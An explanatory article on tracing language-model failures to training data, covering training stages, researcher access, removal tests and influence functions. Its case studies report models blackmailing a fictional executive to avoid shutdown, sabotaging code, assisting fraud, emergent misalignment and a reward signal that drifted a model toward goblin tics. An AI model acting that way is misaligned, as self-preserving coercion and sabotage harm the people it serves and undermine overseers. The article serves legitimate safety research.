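# What training data access outside safety researchers need to attribute model failures

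## How models are trained and what outsiders can see

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the output fits the material and scores that the developer has supplied. The developer is the company or group that trains the model, called the "provider" in European Union law. When a finished model gives dangerous advice or cheats on a task, part of the cause may lie in its training material. Outside researchers, who study a model's safety without working for its developer, can rarely look at that material.

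The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, has made nearly all of the training process public for Olmo 3, its family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources and quantities of data for every training stage, which makes these models a good worked example. As far as outsiders can tell, the big commercial developers go through much the same stages, with different data and far more computing power.

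### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The training software compares the model's prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. To determine the direction of the adjustment, it computes a gradient, which measures how much the prediction error would change if each weight changed slightly. Many influence scores, which estimate how a behavior would change if a training example counted for more or less, are calculated from these gradients.

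Olmo 3's pretraining corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76 percent, academic PDFs about 14 percent and code from GitHub 7 percent. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04 percent. Olmo 3's developers began with 252.6 billion web documents, cut them to about 39 billion by filtering out spam, adult sites, non-English text and the like, and then removed duplicates until 9.7 billion remained. A classifier graded these for quality, and the developers dropped low-graded pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Finding a document in the source pool therefore doesn't show whether the model trained on it, or how many times.

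To choose the proportions of different kinds of pages, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mix, and picked the mix with the best predicted result. Science and software pages ended up with a much larger share than they have on the web.

Commercial developers can draw on more sources of data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which is part of a yearly series that scores AI companies on what they disclose, distinguishes existing public datasets, the developer's own web crawling, usage data such as conversations with its products, licensed material from publishers and platforms, new work by paid contributors, and synthetic data (text generated by other models). Outsiders know little about the licensing contracts, including their total cost.

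After pretraining, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens chosen mainly to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, in a stage called midtraining. More than half of those tokens were synthetic. Some were reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, from models including Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. This complicates attribution, because if Olmo 3 picked up a habit from a Gemini trace, the habit originated in Gemini's training, which Ai2 cannot see. Ai2 then trained Olmo 3 on long documents to prepare it for long inputs, using 100 billion tokens for the larger model, two thirds of them reused from midtraining. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

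### Example answers and preferences

Post-training covers the later stages, which shape behavior. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token calculation as before, but on prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. For the reasoning version of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, Ai2 used about 2.25 million such examples. About 76,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. Ai2 then filtered out examples that mentioned other model developers, or whose reasoning had too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. It evidently thought Olmo 3 could pick up traits from the models that wrote the answers.

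The next stage is preference tuning, where the model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favor the better one. Developers have often used human raters to compare the answers. The raters follow written instructions, which therefore also influence the model indirectly. Ai2 built 200,000 pairs for its reasoning model without human raters. A strong model (Qwen3 32B) wrote each preferred answer, and a much weaker one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected one.

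Ettinger and colleagues report that, at this stage, further fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the strong model's answers alone made it worse, while training it on that model's answers paired with bad ones made it better. An outsider who knows only that such answers were in the training data, and not how they were used, therefore can't tell whether they helped or hurt the model.

### Rewards and graders

Reinforcement learning, the final stage for Olmo 3, works differently. The developer supplies tasks, and the model writes its own attempts. A grader then turns each attempt into a number, the reward signal, which determines the outputs that training will favor. Olmo 3's version compares attempts at the same prompt. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, its advantage is

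*A<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − mean(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>G</sub>*),

where *G* is the number of attempts in the group. Training makes the tokens of an attempt likelier when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right and a right answer earns 1. The mean is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. When all eight earn the same reward there is nothing to learn from, and the software throws the group away.

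Ai2 used about 105,000 prompts for its reasoning model and graded the responses to each kind of prompt differently. For mathematics, a program compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs test cases. For prompts with precise instructions, it checks each constraint. Open-ended chat has no right answer, so another model, Qwen3 32B, scores the response between 0 and 1. When developers rely on human ratings at this stage, they commonly train a separate model to predict the ratings and use it to score responses.

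The model does not learn to predict the test cases, reference answers or judge's instructions used in grading. The grader passes only a score to the training process. If a judge scored flattering replies slightly higher than blunt ones, the trained model would drift toward flattery. A search of the corpus for flattering documents could then find nothing or, worse, find harmless documents that appear to be the cause.

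After Olmo 3's first release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300, and the model's behavior changed even though the prompts stayed the same. An inventory of the datasets would be identical for both versions. The model's score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the list of prompts has no safety category. Its score on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its score on a chat-quality test fell from 74.2 to 69.1. This was one run with no comparison run, so it can't show which grader or which prompts changed the safety score.

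"Training data" therefore covers more than "the corpus". For anyone tracing a failure, it has to include the example answers, preference pairs, tasks, graders, filters and repetition counts, and ideally also the logs of what the model wrote during reinforcement learning and the score each attempt received.

### What outsiders usually have

Most outside researchers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send prompts and receive outputs while the model stays on the developer's servers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access and finds that even the evaluators whom companies invite to test a model before release often get no more. With grey-box access, evaluators also see some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gave each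 token, or may fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds full use of the gradients and of the activations, the intermediate values inside the model as it runs. A developer can offer much of this deeper access through an API too, while keeping the weights on its servers.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model on their own machines and compute a gradient for any text they have. Computing the gradient for a training example requires the example itself, and the weights don't provide a readable record of the training data. A researcher can therefore have extensive access to a model without any access to the data it was trained on.

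Developers differ in what they publish, and the word "open" is used for models with quite different levels of access. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is available only through the developer's products and API. An open-weight model comes with downloadable weights but not the training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write in *Apertus* that developers of open-weight models often reveal very little about the data "beyond the token count". A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code.

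Published weights are a poor sign of openness about anything else. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of just over 40, with training data among the topics companies disclosed least about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also publish weights, averaged 81. The overall average had been 58 the year before, but the team rewrote many of the indicators and changed the set of companies in between, so the size of the drop is somewhat uncertain.

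Researchers who lack the training data can attribute a result to the wrong cause, even when they have the model's weights. Ettinger and colleagues point to published experiments that apply reinforcement learning to open-weight models and measure the gain on benchmark questions. If those questions were already in the undisclosed training data, a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a correct one. The experimenters would then credit the reward for what the model had already learned. To address this, Ai2 published a reinforcement learning dataset after removing its overlap with the pretraining and midtraining data.

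Outsiders can see more of how fully open models, such as Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, were trained. For Olmo 3, Ai2 publishes the data mixes for each stage, the larger pools it drew them from, the post-training sets, the code, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists the base model's training data as released and its use as documented. The published mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, but Ai2 says they contain every token used.

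EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and released intermediate checkpoints and scripts for reproducing the training data. It also removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from crawls made before they opted out. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it was trained further from version 1.0, on 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion more for the larger, and the data remain open.

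Outsiders can study tracing with full access on Olmo and Apertus, but most people use other models. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), project lead Imanol Schlag says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Some failures may appear only in frontier models, and complete data for Olmo or Apertus won't explain those.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Few commercial developers are likely to publish their data as Ai2 does, so the practical debate is about partial access. The least demanding form is a public summary of training content, such as the one the EU AI Act requires developers to publish. Statistics give more detail, such as how much of the data is in each language or how much hazardous material the filters missed. A query interface lets researchers ask questions about a dataset without receiving the dataset itself, which OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation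 to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* demonstrates on a non-public dataset. Under supervised access, researchers work on the real data in an environment they don't control, and someone checks their outputs before release. This is called escrowed access when a third party holds the data and opens it only under agreed conditions.

Charnock and colleagues rank some of these kinds of disclosure by depth. They class a list of included and excluded topics as minimal, the proportion of dual-use material (material with both harmless and dangerous applications) as substantial, and a full breakdown with controlled querying as comprehensive. Their ranking is useful to evaluators who want to know what dangerous things a model might have learned to do. Someone tracing a failure wants to find the particular examples, or the particular grader, that produced a behavior that has already occurred. Which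 of the four kinds of disclosure is enough for that?

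## What it means to trace a failure to data

Suppose a chatbot starts recommending a dangerous home remedy, and a researcher finds the same remedy on an old health forum. She could mean four different things by saying that the advice "came from" the forum, and each needs different evidence.

She might mean only that the forum posts were in the training set, which is a claim of membership. Even with the data, somebody has to decide when two texts count as the same. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, note that OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Researchers without the data try to infer membership from the model's behavior, which is called membership inference. Membership is also weak evidence that the posts led to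 the advice, since a corpus of trillions of tokens contains many pages that had no noticeable effect on any given answer.

She might mean that the advice resembles the posts. Software can measure similarity in wording or in how the model represents texts internally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can return the training documents whose internal representations are most similar to that of its output, but does not claim that those documents influenced the output. For example, the posts and the advice could be alike because both draw on the same book.

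Or she might mean that the model would give the advice less often if it had never trained on the posts. A safety researcher usually needs this causal claim, because it predicts what would happen if the developer removed the data.

Finally, she might mean that someone is to blame. People easily confuse causation with responsibility. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the accountability of a training stage as its causal effect on the finished model. But blame also depends on who could have foreseen the harm and who had a duty to prevent it. Whoever posted the remedy years ago may have helped cause the chatbot's advice without having any duty to the chatbot's users.

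### The removal test

To make the causal claim exact, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a researcher has to specify the behavior, the change to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a different model. Let *B* be the measured behavior (say, the share of answers that recommend the remedy), *D* the training set, *S* the suspect part of it and *T* the training process. The effect of *S* is then

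effect(*S*) = E[*B*(*T*(*D*))] − E[*B*(*T*(*D* without *S*))].

E averages over repeated training runs because two runs on the same data can give slightly different models. If the chatbot recommends the remedy in 12 percent of answers after training with the forum and in 3 percent without it, the forum's effect is 9 percentage points.

The removal test directly measures whether the suspect data caused the failure. Researchers take out the data, retrain the model, and compare the results. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes this test as the natural "ground truth". It has that status because only the data change, as in a controlled experiment. If a training text resembles the model's output only because both draw on a common source, removing the text won't make the behavior disappear.

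Researchers also use removal to check methods that need less compute. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, planted false facts in training data, for instance by swapping Italy for Canada. It then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each altered fact, and retrained the model. Removing the examples chosen by attribution methods reduced false answers more than removing those chosen by simpler baselines.

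Influence scores, which many of those less compute-intensive methods produce, often estimate the effect of giving a training example more weight, which differs slightly from the effect of removing it. Li and colleagues ranked training examples by each effect in a small classifier of clothing images, where exact calculation is possible, and the two rankings diverged. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of added weight would therefore not predict the result of a removal test.

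The main drawback of removal is the amount of computing it takes. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about AI. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips, or more than two years on a single chip. Repeating the runs would have taken too much computing, so they have one result in each condition where the formula requires an average. The larger Olmo 3 model has more than four times as many weights and about ten times as much pretraining text, so a comparable test on it would take roughly fifty times as much computing.

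Repeating pretraining without a suspected set of data tests only whether that set caused the failure. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to fit many experiments into a single pretraining run, provided they don't interfere with each other. Removing fine-tuning data takes far less compute, because the researcher can restart from the last checkpoint before fine-tuning. To do this, an outside researcher needs that checkpoint, the rest of the fine-tuning data and the training settings.

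### Stages, sources, groups and single examples

The suspect set *S* can be any size, from a single document to everything the model learned from in one stage, such as preference tuning. It can be everything from one source, such as the health forum, or a group of examples that share some feature regardless of source, such as all stories about rogue AI.

A claim may be true at one of these levels and false at another. One rogue-AI story among many thousands probably has no measurable effect, though all of them together may have a large one. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) criticize methods that remove one example at a time for missing such collective effects. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, instead compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without a whole group of examples.

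Zhang and colleagues estimate what the final model would have been like if training had skipped a given stage's updates. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after that stage. This is a problem for attributing failures to pretraining, since every other stage comes after it.

### Where removal misleads

Suppose two forums each have enough posts to teach the chatbot the remedy. Removing either one alone would have no effect, so if the researcher tested them separately, she might wrongly conclude that neither forum contributed to the failure. She would have to remove both together to find the cause.

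Web text is highly redundant. Liu and colleagues trained a model, collected 50-token passages that it could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the data and retrained from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and some passages were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the team also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent. A removal test that finds no effect therefore means little unless the researcher could search the whole corpus, not just a list of its sources, for other versions of the suspect text.

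Sometimes a behavior appears only after a model trains on a combination of data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training on the first dataset didn't link German to the name because the name and the number task always occurred together, whereas the ordinary lists included the task without the name.

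They found the same effect with harmful behavior. If an auditor received only the suspicious data, trained a model on it and saw nothing wrong, the auditor would clear data that is dangerous when combined with the rest of the training data.

Removal effects also are not shares of a whole. Removing either set of lists eliminates the German answers, so a removal test attributes the full 72 points to each set, for a total of 144. In the two-forum example, the effects add up to zero. A claim like "30 percent of this behavior came from forums" therefore has no fixed meaning.

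Other data mostly bring out something the model had already learned. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to misbehavior on unrelated topics. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that even before such training, a 14-billion-weight model had a pattern in its activations that separates reckless speakers from cautious ones. After training on bad examples, 27.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, but none were when Nadaf suppressed the pattern throughout that training. Both the bad examples and whatever created the pattern were therefore causes of the misalignment. The model had already been through post-training before the experiment, so the results don't show where the pattern came from.

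Pretraining text is an obvious possible cause of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model that strongly controls the misbehavior. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that this feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining data. This is evidence that the text and the misbehavior are similar, but it doesn't establish that the text caused the misbehavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written documents linked to such features. The misbehavior did not reliably appear, although it did when they turned the same content into instructions and responses. The documents might still matter during pretraining,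 which this experiment did not repeat.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time, but mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

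The first clue came from ChatGPT's traffic. Users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses. The Nerdy instructions asked for a playful mentor, which might explain some of the mentions, but their frequency was growing with each model, so OpenAI suspected that training was involved.

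OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's attempts at the same reinforcement learning tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the attempts with creature words higher.

That reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, which suggested that the habit had transferred. It also described a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning become example answers for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the team identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. If earlier models wrote those examples, the habit produced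 them before they could help reinforce it. A search for similar text would find these examples but not the reward that OpenAI thinks started the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered out data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions.

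The comparison within tasks is good evidence that the reward favored goblins, and the parallel rise is consistent with transfer. But OpenAI reports no removal test, in which a model is trained without that reward and everything else stays the same. Mentions did fall when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that changed the model's instructions, not its training. The later fix changed both the reward and the fine-tuning data, so even if it worked, it couldn't show how much each had contributed.

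OpenAI identified a training stage, a single reward signal within it, and a group of fine-tuning examples that probably spread the habit. An outsider could have found the link to the Nerdy setting by counting mentions of goblins under each personality. Even a full copy of the pretraining corpus would have been little help with the rest of the investigation, which relied on records only OpenAI could look up: the reinforcement learning attempts and their scores, the mention rates over the course of training, and the fine-tuning data.

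Outsiders can build imitation training data. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) took 10,000 user prompts from a public dataset and had an open-weight model answer them under an instruction that borrowed the opening of the Nerdy prompt and required a mention of a goblin. Fine-tuning on the answers that mentioned goblins can give another model the habit of mentioning them, but it can't show how OpenAI's models acquired that habit.

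Outside research on an older tic, the overuse of words like "delve" in scientific prose, has not got much further than this. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparisons between models point to preference training as a plausible contributor, though the exact mechanism remains unsettled.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic has attributed a more serious failure to training data, on weaker evidence. In a 2025 test, it gave models access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 percent of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These rates come from a scenario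 designed to corner the model, and Anthropic says it has not seen the behavior in real use.

In May 2026 the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement reproduced in Futurism's *Blame Game*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical post behind the announcement, gives a more detailed and more cautious account.

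The researchers began with three hypotheses. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, or training for other abilities might have generalized badly. Or safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, without the tools that the model could use in the test.

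Several results fit this view. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude and much more often when it had another name, as if its safety training were tied to the name. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't written to target blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, adds that a scaled-down run of post-training on a smaller model slightly reduced the misbehavior. If post-training had been rewarding the misbehavior, the rate should have gone up.

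This evidence supports the claim that safety training failed to override something the model had learned earlier, but it doesn't show that the model learned it from evil-AI stories. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction, but they report no experiment that removed such stories from pretraining. The success of the good stories doesn't reveal the behavior's source, because new data may suppress a behavior wherever it came from. Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning only in environments aimed at harmlessness, so their results don't rule out a contribution from training for other abilities.

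Tice and colleagues come closest to the missing experiment. They filtered out most text about AI, 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other documents from the same corpus. They then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time on one set of questions and 40 percent on another. The model trained on filtered data chose it 31 and 22 percent of the time. Text about AI, as a group, seems to have caused some of the misaligned choices, at least in small models answering multiple-choice questions.

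But the filter also removed neutral and favorable writing about AI, so the result can't be attributed specifically to stories about evil machines. Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent on the questions those documents were based on and left it at 40 percent on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the unfiltered one. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate from 45 to 9 percent, a much larger drop than filtering produced. The size of a remedy's effect is evidently a poor guide to the size of the cause.

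Anthropic remains responsible for the failure even if its causal claim is right, though Futurism read its statement as shifting the blame to the internet. The company chose the pretraining text and, by its own account, left the gap in the safety training. It also fixed the problem on its own side, since every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 on has scored zero on this evaluation. Other failures remain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in later tests.

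A direct test of the evil-AI explanation would require Claude 4's pretraining corpus, a filter that separates stories about evil AI from other writing about AI, and enough computing power to retrain the model, preferably more than once. Outsiders have none of these except perhaps the filter. Even a developer would rarely use that much computing power to test one possible cause, so most attempts to trace a behavior to pretraining data rely on estimates.

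## How influence is calculated, and what the calculation requires

A removal test suits a researcher who already suspects particular documents. Otherwise, she would have to remove each document in turn and retrain the model every time. For the web documents in Olmo 3's pool, that would take 9.7 billion pretraining runs, and several times as many to average out the differences between runs. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) did this on a tiny scale with GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. Measuring the effect of removing 50 passages, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 took 2,550 training runs.

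Removing single documents would also miss overlaps like the one between the two forums. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, accounts for such overlaps by averaging a document's effect over every possible selection of the other documents. Calculating it for *N* documents takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> training runs, according to *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). For 100 documents, that is more than 10<sup>30</sup> runs.

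Researchers therefore use a model they have already trained to estimate the effect of removing data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, trained 275 models, nearly all of them to check its estimates by removing data and training again. The training took about 5,700 hours on H100 chips. Calculating the estimates took only 190 hours on L40S chips, which are slower.

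### The influence function

Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, or prediction error, over all the examples. If one example *z* counted for slightly more in that average, the best weights would shift slightly, and so would the behavior *B*. The influence of *z* is the rate of that change:

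influence(*z*) = −∇*B* · *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

The terms are easiest to read from right to left. ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the training example *z*, which is also used to update the model during training.

*H* is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the average loss over the whole training set. In directions where the curvature is high, shifting the weights would make the model much worse at predicting the rest of the data, so a single example can move them only a little. The weights can move more freely in directions where it is low. Multiplying the example's pull by the inverse of the Hessian accounts for this difference and gives the predicted movement of the weights.

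∇*B* is the gradient of the behavior, or how much the behavior changes with each weight. The dot product multiplies each weight's predicted movement by this sensitivity and adds up the results. The formula has a minus sign because training moves weights against the gradient. A positive score means the behavior would become stronger if *z* counted for more. Since each of *N* examples counts for 1/*N* of the average, the predicted effect of removing *z* is −influence(*z*)/*N*.

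To use the formula, a researcher has to express the behavior as a number whose gradient can be computed. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a particular reply to a particular prompt. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied a broader behavior, giving harmful answers, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model score them. They then subtracted each question's mean score from its answers' scores, as in the advantage formula for reinforcement learning, and used the differences to weight the answers' gradients. This cancels out whatever good and bad answers share, such as being in English.

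### A model with one weight

Suppose a model with a single weight *θ* estimates the mean of 1, 1 and 4. Its loss on a number *z* is half the squared error, ½(*θ* − *z*)<sup>2</sup>, and the average loss is lowest at *θ* = 2. The behavior is the estimate itself, so its gradient is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 4 is *θ* − *z* = 2 − 4 = −2. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient of the loss rises by 1 when *θ* rises by 1. The influence of the 4 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−2) = 2, and the formula predicts that removing it will change the estimate by −2/3, or about −0.67. Refitting the model to 1 and 1 gives an estimate of 1, a change of −1.

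The formula is wrong by a third because it extends a straight line from the effect of a very small change. If the 4 counts for an extra amount *ε*, the exact estimate is

*θ*(*ε*) = 2 + 2*ε*/(1 + *ε*),

whereas the formula gives 2 + 2*ε*. Removal means *ε* = −1/3, which makes the denominator 2/3 and turns −0.67 into −1. The denominator is the curvature. Removing the 4 takes away a third of what held the estimate in place, but the formula uses the Hessian from before the removal. Adding a second 4 produces the opposite error: the formula predicts a rise of 0.67, and the mean of 1, 1, 4 and 4 is only 0.5 higher.

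With a million numbers, the formula's error from removing one would be about one part in a million. The error becomes large again when a researcher removes a large group at once. If she removed half the numbers, the formula would predict only half of the true change. In a model with many weights, examples also differ in how much curvature they contribute, so the error varies between examples and can change their ranking.

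Adding up scores is also risky because the sum for a group of documents does not equal the group's effect, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns. If the chatbot has learned the remedy well from both forums, its error on the posts is small, so their gradients are small and every post tends to get a low score. The total is then low too, even though removing both forums would end the behavior.

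The formula also holds only if training has reached a single best setting of the weights. Large networks don't meet this condition, because developers stop training earlier and many settings fit the data about equally well. As a result, the curvature is zero or negative in some directions, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. In the one-weight model, damping of 0.1 would raise the curvature to 1.1 and shrink the prediction from −0.67 to −0.61.

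With these repairs, the score estimates how the finished weights would shift if someone adjusted them for *z* while penalizing any move away from their current values and outputs. It no longer estimates the result of retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this local adjustment, and they expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. The scores may therefore not reveal a failure that depends on such a reorganization.

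### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests them against retraining. They draw many random subsets of the training data, often with half the examples in each, and retrain the model on every subset. For each query, such as a passage the model should predict, they record each retrained model's output. They then predict that output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Li, Le and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets, for a total of 500 training runs.

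The LDS compares only the order of predicted and actual results, so a method can score well and still get the size of the effects wrong. In the one-weight model, the training examples 1, 1 and 4 have influence scores of −1, −1 and 2. The three possible pairs of examples have predicted totals of −2, 1 and 1, and actual means of 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The order is right, so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though the formula underestimated the effect of removing the 4 by a third. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method can distinguish a cause of 2 percent of failures from a cause of 20 percent.

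*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the LDS can't evaluate attributions for a particular checkpoint. That is a drawback for safety work, which usually concerns a particular released model.

### The main approximations

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 quintillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse and colleagues adapted to large language models, omits curvature between different layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, as if the two varied independently. It then corrects the strength of the curvature along each eigenvector of this approximation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and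 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to about 50 million.

Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, in which a model combines information from different tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that this omission lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 on a very small model.

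EK-FAC makes the curvature practical to compute, but the researcher still needs the gradient of every example she wants to score. For a whole pretraining corpus, getting these gradients takes as much compute as pretraining. The gradients are too large to store, so she must recompute them for each new batch of queries. Grosse and colleagues tried a keyword filter that kept the 10,000 sequences with the most words in common with the query. Such a filter can miss sequences that share a theme with the query but few words, and these were the most interesting influences in their largest model.

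Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn, from 2020, adds up these dot products over several checkpoints, so it can register what the model learned early on, when its errors were still large. But without curvature, common features of the data can obscure the specific ones. In tests on GPT-2 small, Li, Le and colleagues found that dot products reached an LDS of 0.06, while a method that combined stored gradients of the same size with curvature reached 0.31. Dividing each gradient by its length gives cosine similarity, which stops examples with large gradients from dominating. Paulo and colleagues used cosine similarity for most of their models because it is much faster than EK-FAC.

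TRAK, from 2023, makes the gradients small enough to store by multiplying each one by a random matrix. This produces a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving which gradients are similar. TRAK also estimates the curvature from these lists, which the researcher computes once and reuses for every later query. The shorter lists lose some detail and still take up a lot of storage. LoGRA, a later method of the same type, needed 575 gibibytes (GiB) for GPT-2 small's 119 million training tokens, or about five kilobytes per token. When Li, Le and colleagues cut that to 36 GiB by shortening the lists, LoGRA's LDS fell from 0.31 to 0.14.

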